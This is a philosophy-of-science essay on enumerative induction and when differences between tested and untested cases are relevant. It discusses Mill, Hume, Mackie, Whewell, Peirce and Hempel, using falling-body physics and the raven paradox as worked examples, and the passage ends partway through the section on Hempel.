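# Induction from a few tested cases: which differences between tested and untested things matter

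## Why is one test sometimes enough and a thousand sometimes too few?

Inductive inference is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. Its simplest form is enumerative induction: someone examines a number of As, finds that each is B, and infers that all As are B. Everyday life and the sciences depend on such inferences, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what, if anything, justifies them. A more practical difficulty is that some enumerative inductions are safe on very little evidence, while others have turned out false after centuries of agreeing observations, even though they have the same logical form.

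Suppose an experimenter pumps the air out of a tall chamber and drops an iron ball and a brass ball in it side by side. They land together, and she concludes that all bodies, including elephants, fall alike in a vacuum. Most people who remember some physics will agree with her, although an elephant has little in common with a brass ball. Europeans had seen only white swans for as long as they had kept records, and they concluded that all swans are white. Then travellers found black swans in Australia, which resemble white ones in nearly everything but colour. If overall resemblance were what mattered, the inference about elephants would be the riskier one.

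The two balls are the tested cases, and the elephant is one of the target cases, the unexamined things to which the conclusion extends. Tested and target cases always differ somehow, if only in place or time, so a difference undermines the inference only if it is relevant, meaning that it bears on whether the target cases have the property in question. The experimenter also has background knowledge, which is whatever she accepts about falling, metals and animals before she drops anything.

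In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while at other times countless agreeing instances, with no known exception, do very little to establish a universal proposition. Anyone who could answer this, he thought, would have solved the problem of induction. His example of a sufficient single instance is a chemist who announces a new substance and describes its properties. Other chemists take the description to hold for every sample of the substance, and they repeat the experiment only if they doubt that he carried it out properly. His contrasting example is the claim that all crows are black. In his view, all the black crows seen since the beginning of the world would not outweigh one fully trustworthy witness who reported catching a grey one in a partly explored region.

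The generalization that all swans are white failed partly because nobody had looked everywhere. Mill held that an unbroken run of instances justifies a universal conclusion only for people who have reason to think they would have heard of any exception, and Europeans who knew nothing of Australia had no such reason. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemist can generalize soundly from one sample without direct knowledge of any other.

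Mill came closer with another comparison, between black swans and the men reported by the Roman naturalist Pliny, whose heads grew beneath their shoulders. Before anyone in Europe had seen a black swan, the direct evidence against both was about equally good, yet it was reasonable to find the swans easier to believe in. Mill's reason was that animals vary more in colour than in general anatomical structure, and that people know this from experience of other animals. Someone who weighs the evidence about swans therefore uses a wider generalisation, about how far colour varies within animal kinds, to judge how strongly a run of white swans supports the claim that all swans are white. Mill regarded this correction of a narrow generalisation by a wider one as the real pattern of scientific induction.

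The suggestion seems right but incomplete, because someone may know that colour varies among animals without knowing what it varies with. A zoologist who knew that plumage often changes from continent to continent, but hardly at all from one lake to the next, could trust the inference from English swans to Danish ones and distrust the inference from either to Australian ones. She has to know which differences a particular property varies with. Mill had identified this difficulty a few pages earlier. Whatever is true in one case, he wrote, is true in all cases of a certain description, and "the only difficulty is, to find what description."

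### Hume's problem, and why solving it would not be enough

David Hume raised a related and better-known problem in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He asked what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. This inference needs the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Leah Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume argued that nobody can prove this premise by logic alone, since the course of nature could change without contradiction. Nor can anyone support it from experience by pointing out that nature has been uniform so far, because that argument already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. He concluded that people move from old cases to new ones by habit rather than reasoning. He did not advise them to stop making such inferences, and wrote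 that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience.

Even if someone answered Hume by proving that nature is uniform, the proof would hardly help the experimenter with her two balls. Nature is uniform in some respects and not in others, and she would still have to find out which. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. By the 39th birthday, the generalisation has thirty-nine instances and no exceptions, but the next birthday will refute it.

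*The Problem of Induction*, the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Henderson's replaced, draws an even sharper contrast between the claim that everyone seated on a bus is moving northward and the claim that everyone seated on it was born on a prime-numbered day of the month. Suppose we check ten passengers and both claims are true of all ten. The tested and untested passengers are the same for both claims, and so is the count. Yet one passenger would have been enough for the first claim, because the bus carries everyone in the same direction. For the second, checking ten passengers gives almost no information about the eleventh, whose chance of a prime-numbered birthday is still roughly one in three (eleven of the days from 1 to 31 are prime). Unless we have background knowledge that changes this, for instance that a club for people with such birthdays has hired the bus,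 the number of agreeing cases makes almost no difference.

Hume remarked that nothing is more alike than eggs, yet nobody expects every egg to taste the same just because they look alike. People become confident, he said, only after a long run of trials. He asked how a hundred instances could support a conclusion that one does not, if the hundred are no different from the one, and said he could not find or imagine the reasoning.

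The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, however, cites a passage in the *Treatise* of 1739 where Hume accepts that a single experiment can reveal a cause, provided that the experimenter has first removed "all foreign and superfluous circumstances". He explained that such an experiment relies on the principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which millions of experiments support. This explains the confidence of Mill's chemist, who relies on a great deal of earlier chemistry. But the principle does not specify which similarities between objects matter or which circumstances are superfluous. According to the encyclopedia, an experimenter normally learns that from a series of trials, changing one circumstance at a time, so even a single decisive experiment normally depends on other trials.

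Several philosophers think Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all inductions. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, whose argument Henderson reports, argue that he confused the claim that every inductive inference presupposes something with the claim that all inductive inferences presuppose the same thing. The first can be true while the second is false, just as everyone can have a mother without one woman being everyone's mother. On this view, the inference about the elephant presupposes that a body's material, its bulk and whether it is alive don't affect how it falls in a vacuum. The inference about the northbound passengers presupposes something unrelated, that people seated on a bus go where it goes.

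### Falling in a vacuum and falling in air

Whether a difference is relevant depends on the property under consideration, and with falling bodies one can put figures to this. In a vacuum the only force on a falling body is its weight, which is its mass m times the gravitational acceleration g. Newton's second law gives the acceleration as force divided by mass, so a = mg/m = g. The mass cancels, and nothing about size, shape or material is left in the result. (That weight is proportional to mass in every material is itself an empirical claim, one that physicists have tested to very high precision.)

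In air there is a second force, the drag, which pushes upward on the falling body. For large objects it grows roughly as the square of the speed. NASA's *Terminal Velocity Interactive* writes the drag as D = CρAv²/2, where ρ is the density of the air, A the area that the body presents to it, v the speed, and C a drag coefficient that depends mainly on shape. The acceleration is now g − D/m, and here the mass does not cancel. As the body speeds up, the drag rises until it equals the weight, and from then on the body falls at a constant terminal speed:

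v = √(2mg/ρCA)

Among bodies of the same shape and density, mass grows as the cube of length and area as the square. The ratio m/A therefore grows in proportion to length, and terminal speed grows as the square root of length. A body a hundred times as long has ten times the terminal speed.

Two balls with the density of water (1,000 kg per cubic metre), which is close to that of an animal's body, will serve as examples. One is 2 cm across and has a mass of about 4 grams, less than most mice. The other is 2 metres across and has a mass of about 4.2 tonnes, a reasonable weight for an elephant. For a sphere, the formula becomes v = √(4δdg/3ρC), where δ is the density of the ball and d is its diameter. Nave's *Terminal Velocity* gives the drag coefficient of a sphere as about 0.5, and air near the ground has a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic metre. The table also gives the speed of each ball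 at the bottom of a shaft 1,000 yards (914 metres) deep. In air, this speed follows from v² = u²(1 − e^(−2gx/u²)), where u is the terminal speed and x is the depth, and in a vacuum from v² = 2gx.

| Ball | Mass | Terminal speed in air | Speed at 914 m, in air | Speed at 914 m, in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm across | 4.2 g | 21 m/s | 21 m/s | 134 m/s |
| 2 m across | 4.2 tonnes | 209 m/s | 121 m/s | 134 m/s |

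In a vacuum, a thousandfold or millionfold difference in mass doesn't affect how fast a ball falls. In air, the small ball stops accelerating within the first hundred metres or so, while the large one reaches the bottom at nearly six times the small ball's speed and is still accelerating. Material also matters in air. The Physics Hypertextbook applies the same formula to a lead ball about 1.4 cm across and gets a terminal speed of nearly 58 m/s, although that ball is smaller than the small one in the table.

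The figure of 209 m/s may be wrong, because it assumes that a sphere's drag coefficient stays at 0.5 at any size and speed. NASA warns users of its calculator that a coefficient measured at low speed gives wrong answers for bodies falling near or above the speed of sound, where shock waves form, and 209 m/s is already about six-tenths of the speed of sound. Applying the 0.5 from small, slow spheres to a large, fast one is another induction from tested cases to an untested one, and here the differences in size and speed may well matter.

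Suppose an experimenter repeats the original experiment in air, dropping an iron ball and a brass ball, each 2 cm across, from a height of 2 metres. They land within a millimetre of each other, because the metals have similar densities and neither ball has time to pick up much speed. She sees the same result as in the vacuum. If she concludes that all bodies fall alike in air, she is wrong, and a thousand repetitions with the same two balls would not show her the mistake.

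*On Being the Right Size*, an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane printed in Harper's Magazine in March 1926, describes the consequences for animals. A mouse that falls down a thousand-yard mine shaft onto fairly soft ground gets a slight shock and walks away; a rat dies, a man breaks and a horse splashes. Haldane explains this by scaling. If an animal's length, breadth and height are all divided by ten, its weight falls to a thousandth but its surface only to a hundredth, so air resistance is ten times greater relative to its weight. Somebody who had tested only mice, however many, and concluded that mammals survive long falls would have made the same mistake as somebody who had seen only white swans and concluded that all swans are white.

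Haldane's other examples show that even among animals, size is not relevant to everything. A man scaled up to sixty feet would weigh a thousand times as much, but his bones would have only a hundred times the cross-section. Since a human thigh-bone breaks under about ten times the human weight, he would break his thighs at the first step. Size has surprisingly little effect, however, on how high an animal can jump. The energy needed to jump to a given height is proportional to the animal's weight, and so is the energy its muscles can supply, if they make up a constant fraction of the body. The weight cancels, much as the mass did in the vacuum. Haldane put the flea's jump at about two feet and the man's at about five, and he attributed part of the gap to the flea's less efficient muscles. The height of a flea's jump is therefore the property to project, or extend to the untested case of a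 man-sized flea. People who think such a flea could jump a thousand feet have instead projected the ratio of the jump to the flea's length. Both projections start from the same observations of fleas, but whether size matters depends on which property is projected.

### What an answer to Mill has to supply

According to the equations, a difference matters to terminal speed if and only if it changes m, C, A or ρ (or g, on another planet). But people had to drop things and generalise from the results before they had these equations, and for swans, new drugs or foreign economies there is often no equation. An answer to Mill's question must therefore begin with a definition of relevance that does not depend on already knowing the law. The definition should explain what it means for size to be relevant to terminal speed but not to acceleration in a vacuum, and it should also cover the bus, where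 the property changes and everything else stays fixed. There may be no such definition that is both general and useful. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes that view of the broader question of what separates good inductions from bad, and holds that we can expect only partial answers.

A definition alone would not help the experimenter, who needs a way to find out which differences are relevant in her case. She cannot test them all, because any two things differ in indefinitely many ways. She also cannot wait until she has examined the target cases, because the inference was meant to make that unnecessary. Repeating the test on more balls of the same two metals is easy and guards against handling errors, but it would not have revealed the effect of size in air.

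She also needs a reason to trust what she finds. Mill answered that experience shows which kinds of uniformity are dependable, so the inference about swans relies on a wider one about animal colours. That wider inference needs support too. If Sober and Okasha are right that each induction has its own presupposition, the demand for support leads back from one induction to another rather than in Hume's circle. Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, but Sober thinks the sceptical conclusion survives largely intact. The same problem arises for the elephant, because people learned that being alive makes no difference to a fall in a vacuum from particular falling bodies, each of which also differed from an elephant in some way.

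## How do Mill's methods separate relevant from irrelevant differences?

Nobody can test every difference between two things, but an experimenter can arrange her tests to rule some out as irrelevant. If she changes one thing about a falling body, keeps everything else the same and gets the same result, the change did not affect that result. In Book III of *A System of Logic*, Mill turned this idea into five methods for finding the cause of a phenomenon among the circumstances that accompany it. Two of them have forerunners in Hume's *Treatise*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that when different objects have the same effect, they must produce it through some shared quality, and that when similar objects have different effects, something in which they differ must be responsible.

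The method of agreement compares several cases in which a phenomenon occurs. If the cases have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause (or the effect) of the phenomenon. *Mill's Methods of Induction*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1967), gives the example of people who have the same disease and differ in race, living conditions and most of their diet, but have all gone without fresh fruit and vegetables.

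In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case in which the phenomenon occurs with one in which it does not. The two cases must be alike in every circumstance except one. In Mackie's example, a smith heats and hammers two similar pieces of iron in the same way but dips only one of them in water while it is hot. That piece comes out harder. The dipping is therefore the cause of the extra hardness or an indispensable part of the cause, since the heating and hammering may be needed too.

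Often no single pair of cases differs in just one respect. In the joint method of agreement and difference, the investigator compares several cases that have the phenomenon with several that lack it, looking for a circumstance present in every case of the first group and absent from every case of the second. In the method of residues, she subtracts the part of the phenomenon that known causes account for and attributes the rest to the remaining circumstances. If she can increase or reduce a suspected cause but not remove it, she can use the method of concomitant variations, checking whether the phenomenon grows or shrinks along with it.

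### A sheet of paper and four things that might matter

Suppose an experimenter wants to know why some objects fall slowly. She drops them from 2 metres and calls a fall slow if it takes more than a second. She suspects four factors: material, weight, shape and the presence of air.

| Drop | Material | Weight | Shape | Air | Time | Slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | 5 g | flat sheet | present | about 2 s | yes |
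| 2 | aluminium | 5 g | flat sheet | present | about 2 s | yes |
| 3 | paper | 5 g | flat sheet | absent | 0.64 s | no |
| 4 | paper | 5 g | crumpled ball | present | 0.66 s | no |
| 5 | paper | 500 g | flat stack | present | 0.66 s | no |
| 6 | steel | 500 g | ball | absent | 0.64 s | no |

The sheets are the size of ordinary office paper, the stack is a hundred of them glued together, and the crumpled ball is 5 cm across. The times come from the drag formula, with a drag coefficient of about 1.2 for the flat objects and 0.5 for the ball. A real sheet flutters, so 2 seconds is a rough figure.

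Drops 1 and 2 differ only in material and both are slow, so she strikes material off the list. Drops 1 and 3 differ only in whether air is present, and only drop 1 is slow, so air stays on the list. Shape stays on the list for the same reason after she compares drops 1 and 4, as does weight after she compares drops 1 and 5. In these trials, a slow fall requires a light, flat body and air.

In the vacuum, drop 6 differs from drop 3 in material, weight and shape but takes the same time. This does not show that all three factors are irrelevant, because the effects of several changes can cancel. Drops 4 and 5 differ in weight and shape and take the same time, although she already knows that both factors matter in air. Crumpling a sheet and adding ninety-nine more to it happen to shorten the fall by almost the same amount. A factor counts as irrelevant only if it varies while the others stay fixed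 and the effect does not change. She should therefore change the material, the weight and the shape one at a time in the vacuum too.

If she had no vacuum pump, she could use the method of residues. A body that falls 2 metres under gravity alone takes √(2 × 2/9.81) = 0.64 seconds. The flat sheet takes about 2 seconds, so something besides gravity must account for the other 1.4 seconds. If she had a pump that removed only some of the air, she could use the method of concomitant variations, and would find that the sheet falls faster as the air gets thinner.

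### What the experimenter has to assume

Drops 1 and 2 prove only that a body need not be made of paper to fall slowly. A conclusion about causes needs further premises, which Mackie worked out. He treats a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition, meaning that the phenomenon never occurs without it and always occurs with it. He defines causes relative to a field, which is a set of background conditions, such as drops of 2 metres near the ground. He then assumes that the phenomenon has a necessary and sufficient condition in that field, and that this condition is either on a limited list of candidates or made up of items on the list.

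Observations then serve only to eliminate candidates. If the phenomenon occurs when a candidate is absent, that candidate is not necessary for it, and if the phenomenon fails to occur when a candidate is present, that candidate is not sufficient.

If the cause is exactly one item on the list of candidates, each of Mill's methods becomes a valid deduction. In the method of agreement, every candidate except A is missing from at least one case where the phenomenon occurs, so none of the others is necessary, and A must be the cause. In the method of difference, only A is present in the case with the phenomenon and absent from the case without it. Each of the others is either absent from the first case, and so not necessary, or present in the second, and so not sufficient. The joint method uses the same two eliminations over more cases. The method of residues is the method of difference with a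 calculated case in place of an observed one, as when the experimenter without a pump works out drop 3 from the law of gravity. For concomitant variations, Mackie assumes that the size of the effect depends wholly on the size of one candidate. If the effect varies while every candidate but A stays constant, it cannot depend wholly on any of the others, so it depends on A.

The drops in air refute the assumption of a single cause. Drop 2 is slow without paper. Drop 3 has both lightness and flatness, and drop 4 has air, but neither is slow. So none of the four candidates can be the cause on its own. Mackie considers such a contradiction useful because it shows that one of the investigator's assumptions is wrong. If she now allows the cause to be a combination of candidates, that combination must be present in drop 2, so it cannot include paper. It must also be absent from drops 3, 4 and 5,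 which lack only air, flatness and lightness respectively, so it must include all three.

Mackie distinguishes eight grades of this assumption. The strictest allows only a single listed cause, and the loosest allows any combination of the listed factors and their absences, including alternatives. Under the loosest assumption, a pair of cases that differ only in A shows only that A is a necessary part of some sufficient condition. To identify the whole cause, the investigator would have to observe every combination of factors. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n factors, so testing four factors takes sixteen drops and testing twenty takes more than a million.

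Mill assumed that phenomena have causes because he accepted the law of universal causation, which says that every event follows invariably and unconditionally from some set of earlier conditions. He based this law not on instinct but on simple enumeration, the same unreliable procedure that had led Europeans to believe all swans were white. He thought enumeration was safer here because the law covers every kind of event, so people would have had a chance to notice an exception anywhere. *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)*, by John Skorupski in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005), describes Mill's view that everyday generalisations accumulate until they justify the belief that events in general have causes. That belief makes the methods of elimination possible, and their success in turn strengthens the belief.

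Even if Mill is right about this, the law of causation is not enough for the experimenter. She needs only slow falling to have a cause, not every event in the universe, but she also needs that cause to be on her list, and no law of causation supplies a list. According to Mackie, an established science can narrow the list a great deal. Without one, people look near the effect in space and time. The physicist Henri Becquerel, who carried radium in a bottle in his pocket, traced a burn to the radium because it was the only plausible difference between the inflamed patch of skin and the rest of him. In *Logic*, Carveth Read borrows an example of a list of possible causes from the philosopher Alexander Bain. The north-east wind makes people in Britain feel unwell, and winds are known to do harm by being violent, too hot or cold, too dry or damp, electrically charged, or full of dust and vapours.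 An investigator who starts from this list is relying on what people have already learned about other winds. Mackie accepts that although the methods are deductively valid, the assumptions they need are general claims that require inductive support of their own, so the methods do not solve Hume's problem.

To show that a factor is irrelevant, the experimenter needs a further assumption. In Mackie's version, any change in a relevant factor changes the effect when the other factors are held constant. This assumption is strong and often false. For example, a magnet visibly attracts neither a brass ball nor an aluminium one, but someone who concluded that material is irrelevant to magnetic attraction would be wrong, because a magnet attracts iron. The experimenter reasons the same way when she rules out material because paper and aluminium fall alike. Her conclusion is true of a fall in air,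 once weight and shape are fixed, but testing two materials does not justify it unless she already has some reason to think that a third would behave like them. The same difficulty arises with the elephant, because nobody in the workshop has dropped anything made of its material.

### Several causes, mingled causes and missing causes

Mill pointed out that the same effect can have different causes on different occasions, which he called plurality of causes, and that this undermines the method of agreement. If two great artists have only one circumstance of their upbringing in common, that circumstance need not have made them great, because each may have become great through a different cause. In Mackie's terms, the necessary condition may be "B or C", which is met in both cases when B is present in one and C in the other.

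Mill's main reply was that the method of difference does not have this weakness. If adding A to a situation brings about the effect, A was at least part of the cause on that occasion, even if something else produces the effect elsewhere. He also thought that more cases, if varied, could make up for the weakness in the method of agreement. If A is followed by the effect in many different settings, either A is connected with the effect or there are about as many separate causes as settings, and the second becomes harder to believe with each new setting. But Mill could not say how many settings are enough, and left that to the theory of probability.

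Interacting causes worried Mill more. Sometimes, he wrote, causes combine to produce something unlike their separate effects, as hydrogen and oxygen combine to form water. Nobody could predict water from studying either gas alone, so somebody has to try the combination. The result is at least easy to notice. In mechanics, by contrast, the separate effects continue and add up, and one can hide another completely, as when two equal and opposite forces leave a body at rest. Mill therefore wanted scientists to state causal laws as tendencies. On this view, a balloon that stays up still obeys the law that heavy bodies fall, because it tends to fall but the surrounding air prevents it. Air also slows every other falling body, though people notice only when the effect is large.

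This way of speaking protects the law, but it does not help someone predict what a new body will do in air. Mill recommended deduction for that: find the law of each cause separately, calculate their joint effect, and check the result against experience. He doubted that direct experiment could identify the effect of one cause when many are at work. His example was whether mercury cures a certain disease. Patients recover without mercury and fail to recover with it, because so much else affects them. Mill doubted that two patients alike in all respects but one had ever existed, and even if they had, no doctor could know it. He made exceptions for a few powerful remedies, such as quinine and lime juice, and expected the difficulty to be even greater in politics.

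Mill was too pessimistic about medicine. Mackie observes that an experiment with a control group applies the method of difference, and that statistical methods extend it. Doctors who randomly assign many patients to receive mercury or no mercury don't need two identical patients, because the other influences will tend to balance between the groups. By comparing the groups, they learn the average effect on patients like those in the trial, but not which factors make mercury work better in some patients than in others.

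A cause may also be missing from the list. Suppose the experimenter makes a hollow ball of tissue paper, 25 cm across and 5 g in weight, and drops it in air. Its entries in her table would be the same as those for drop 4: paper, 5 grams, a ball, air present. But it takes well over a second to land. Under her assumptions, two cases that agree on every candidate must agree in the effect, so one of the assumptions is false. Mackie calls the methods self-correcting because an investigator who meets such a contradiction has to look beyond her original list. Here she would soon notice that the two balls differ in size.

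She finds this out only because she happened to drop a large ball. If every ball in her workshop had been small, her list would have seemed complete. A relevant factor missing from the list never produces a contradiction if it stays constant through all the tests, but it may change in the target cases. Europeans had this problem with swans, because whatever made Australian swans black did not vary among the swans they had seen. Mill knew that unknown causes were a danger and suggested repeating an experiment in circumstances so different that no unknown cause is likely to be present in all of them. This helps when the factor varies across circumstances the experimenter can reach. For other factors, he limited the inference instead, saying that a regularity nobody has traced to its causes should be trusted only within the range of experience and in adjacent cases.

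### Whewell: where does the list come from?

William Whewell, a Cambridge scientist and historian of science, thought that Mill's methods began after the difficult work was done. He made this criticism in a pamphlet that became a chapter of his *Philosophy of Discovery* (1860). Mill had written of circumstances A, B and C followed by effects a, b and c. Whewell objected that the facts of nature do not come already sorted in this way, and that the hardest part of research is finding the concepts needed to sort them. His favourite example was the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who had a long record of the positions of Mars but could make sense of them only by applying the idea of an ellipse.

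The falling paper supports Whewell. The experimenter has discovered that weight, shape and size all matter in air. She could keep adding rows to her table, but she needs the ratio of weight to area, on which terminal speed depends. This ratio is low for a flat sheet or a hollow tissue ball and much higher for a crumpled sheet or a thick stack. It explains most of the table, but she has to think of it herself, because comparing rows in terms of "flat" and "light" will not produce it. Mackie concedes something close to this when he says that concomitant variations can identify the factors on which an effect depends, but that finding the formula is a separate task.

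Mill agreed that comparing cases requires general concepts, but thought the investigator could get them from the comparison itself. He also replied that rules of proof are worth having even if they are not rules of discovery, just as a logician's account of when an argument is valid is useful even though somebody else must think of the argument. Mackie adds that a crude list can be a step towards a better one. Experiments may first show that drinking wine causes intoxication, and later ones that only one ingredient of the wine is needed. The first result was correct as far as it went, and it helped people decide what to test next.

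These replies seem to me adequate as a defence of the methods as tests, and they leave Whewell's point about discovery standing.

 

Whewell's alternative was the hypothetical method, in which a scientist accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the observations. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mill refused to count this as proof because two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes explain the same facts about equally well, and there may be others nobody has thought of. He raised this objection even to the wave theory of light. But Mill's own methods have a similar weakness, because a cause nobody has thought of will not be on the list of candidates.

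### Peirce: resemblance and random samples

Mill held that every induction has an unstated premise that nature is uniform. *Reviving Material Theories of Induction* (McCaskey, 2020) traces this view to the Oxford logician Richard Whately. In *The Order of Nature* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attacked the premise. He took it to mean that what happens once will happen again in sufficiently similar circumstances, and argued that "sufficiently similar" has no definite meaning until someone says which similarities count.

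Peirce argues by counting properties. For any group of things, he says, there is some property that all its members have and nothing else has, even if it is only the property of being one of them. Suppose a world contains five things: an iron ball, a brass ball, an elephant, a swan and a sheet of paper. They form 31 possible groups, and so have 31 properties. The iron ball and the brass ball are together in eight of these groups, because each of the other three things can be either in or out (2 × 2 × 2). Every other pair, including the iron ball and the elephant, is also together in eight. If all properties count equally, then every pair is equally alike, and the brass ball is no more like the iron ball than the elephant is.

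This argument does less damage to Mill's methods than to his principle of uniformity. An experimenter who compares drops 1 and 2 checks four factors rather than counting resemblances, and her list has already excluded nearly all of Peirce's properties. But the argument does show that the methods depend on such a list, because without one, no two cases could ever differ in only one respect.

Peirce proposed to do without a list of causes. An investigator should name the property she is interested in before she looks, and then draw her specimens at random from the whole class. To show why the order matters, he took the ages at death of the first five poets in a biographical dictionary: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. In each case the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Only 33 of the 90 two-digit numbers have this property, so the chance of finding it in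 five numbers picked at random is about 1 in 150. The result would have been striking if somebody had predicted it, but Peirce looked for a pattern after seeing the ages, and there are endless patterns of this sort, so he was bound to find one. A property found this way is only a suggestion, which has to be tested on a second sample.

Random drawing deals with differences that nobody has listed. If a tenth of all swans were black and someone drew fifty at random from the whole species, the chance of seeing no black ones would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. She would not need to know whether colour varies with climate, diet or continent, because every swan would have the same chance of being drawn. Random drawing also works for proportions. If three-quarters of a random handful of beans are black, that supports the conclusion that about three-quarters of the bag is black. Peirce complained that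 Mill's principle could hardly explain this inference, because the principle concerns what always happens.

He also rejected Mill's view that the induction about swans was bad. He thought the white swans had made it quite probable that all swans are white, until zoologists learned how much colour varies in other animals. That knowledge would have lowered the probability by deduction from a general truth about animals, not because the original induction was faulty.

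By Peirce's own standard, however, the induction was faulty. He required specimens to be drawn at random from the whole class in question, but Europeans had drawn all of theirs from northern-hemisphere swans. An Australian swan had no chance of being sampled, so the figure of 1 in 200 does not apply, and would not even if they had looked at a million swans. The experimenter with her metal balls has the same problem. She can draw at random from the balls in her workshop, but her conclusion is about all bodies, and she cannot give every body an equal chance of being dropped.

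## What did Hempel count as relevant?

Mill's methods need a list of possible causes, and Peirce's random samples need access to the whole class. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel looked for a rule that would need neither. Deductive logic can show that an argument is valid whatever it is about. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) hoped to do the same for evidence, using the form of a hypothesis and of an observation report to tell whether the report supports the hypothesis.

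Hempel used the idea of relevance for different purposes at different times, so "Hempel's relevance criterion" does not name a single doctrine. In 1945 he defined what makes evidence relevant to a hypothesis. In a 1965 essay he specified which facts about an individual case a statistical explanation must take into account. In a 1966 textbook he discussed which changes of circumstance make a series of tests more convincing. The two later discussions come closer to the question about the elephant, and both rely on background knowledge, which he had deliberately kept out of the 1945 definition.

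### Nicod's criterion and the ravens

According to Hempel, a finding is relevant to a hypothesis if and only if it confirms or disconfirms that hypothesis. An investigator therefore cannot collect the relevant data before thinking of a hypothesis. The hard part is to say when a finding confirms a hypothesis.

Hempel began with a rule that the French philosopher Jean Nicod had written down and that many people use without stating it. Nicod's criterion applies to hypotheses of the form "all As are B". An A that is B confirms the hypothesis, and an A that is not B disconfirms it. A black raven therefore confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel added a third clause, that anything that is not an A is irrelevant.

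"All ravens are black" makes the same claim as "whatever is not black is not a raven". Yet by Nicod's criterion, a black raven confirms the first sentence and is irrelevant to the second, while a white swan confirms the second and is irrelevant to the first. Hempel therefore required that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirm every logically equivalent one, which he called the equivalence condition. His main argument for it was that scientists derive predictions from a hypothesis in whichever wording is convenient, and it would be absurd for a prediction's support to depend on which wording they used.

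Hempel still thought that an A that is B confirms that all As are B, at least for simple hypotheses like this one. Together with the equivalence condition, this produces the raven paradox. A white swan is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms that whatever is not black is not a raven, and therefore also that all ravens are black. If the hypothesis is reworded again, every object that is black or is not a raven confirms it. Hempel (1946), in *A Note on the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, repeated his critic C. H. Whiteley's example of a white elephant. By the same reasoning, an elephant standing in a zoo confirms that all bodies falling in a vacuum accelerate at g, because the elephant is not falling in a vacuum.

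Whiteley thought such results false. He also held that one black raven is no evidence that all ravens are black, though a series of them is. Hempel replied that one instance and several differ only in degree, so if several can confirm a hypothesis, one can too.

Hempel considered restricting the hypothesis to ravens by giving it a "field of application", but decided that this would misrepresent how scientists use laws. When a substance does not turn a flame yellow, chemists use the law that all sodium salts burn yellow to infer that it contains no sodium salt. They apply the law before they know whether they have a sodium salt. Hempel concluded that the paradox is a psychological illusion, which he explained with another flame test.

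Suppose somebody holds a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, and the flame does not turn yellow. This would seem silly as support for the law that sodium salts turn a flame yellow. If she had instead tested an unknown substance, seen no yellow, and then found by analysis that it contained no sodium salt, most people would agree that the law had passed a test. The observations are the same in both cases, but she knew beforehand that the ice contained no sodium salt, so no colour of flame could have counted against the law. Hempel thought people find the ice absurd as evidence because they bring in this extra knowledge. He held that, to judge what a report itself supports, they should pretend to have no other evidence about the hypothesis, which he called a methodological fiction.

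The fiction removes the paradox, but also the background knowledge that made Mill distrust the white swans. Many later philosophers have preferred to keep such knowledge and measure how much each observation supports a law. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had already proposed this in 1940. She argued that, because there are far fewer ravens than non-black things, a black raven supports the law much more than a white swan does.

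Suppose there are 1,000 ravens and a million non-black things, and the only alternative to the law that all ravens are black is that 100 of them are not. Someone gives the law and the alternative equal probability. If she picks a raven at random and it is black, the probability of the law rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.526. If she picks a non-black thing at random and it is not a raven, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9999), or about 0.500025. The second increase is about a thousand times smaller. In their textbook chapter *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon explain that sampling ravens is the riskier test of the law, because if some ravens are not black, someone who samples ravens is much more likely to find one than someone who samples non-black things.

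### The satisfaction criterion and the two balls

In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945), Hempel replaced Nicod's criterion with what he called the satisfaction criterion. It uses the development of a hypothesis for a finite set of individuals, which is what the hypothesis would assert if only those individuals existed. For two objects a and b, the development of "everything is P" is "a is P and b is P", and the development of "something is P" is "a is P or b is P". A report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails the development of the hypothesis for the objects the report mentions. It confirms, in the general sense, any hypothesis that follows from sentences it directly confirms.

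To apply this to the falling balls, let L(x, y) mean that x and y land together, where x and y are any bodies released together in the vacuum chamber. "All bodies fall alike" then becomes:

H: for every x and every y, L(x, y).

For the iron ball i and the brass ball b, the development of H is:

L(i, i) and L(i, b) and L(b, i) and L(b, b).

The experimenter saw that L(i, b). The other three clauses are trivial, since a ball lands together with itself and the order of the names makes no difference. But the criterion depends only on logical form, so she has to include them in her report. Earman and Salmon think this requirement is too strict, because a report that lacks one of the clauses can still support such a hypothesis. Once she has added the three clauses, the report entails the development of H and therefore confirms H. It also confirms whatever follows from H, including L(e, i), the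 claim that an elephant e would land together with the iron ball.

So the two balls count as evidence about the elephant, even though this result doesn't depend on any facts about elephants. In the same sense, ten bus passengers moving northward confirm that the eleventh is moving northward, and ten passengers with prime-numbered birthdays confirm that the eleventh has one too. The two small balls that landed together after a 2-metre drop in air also confirm the false claim that all bodies fall alike in air.

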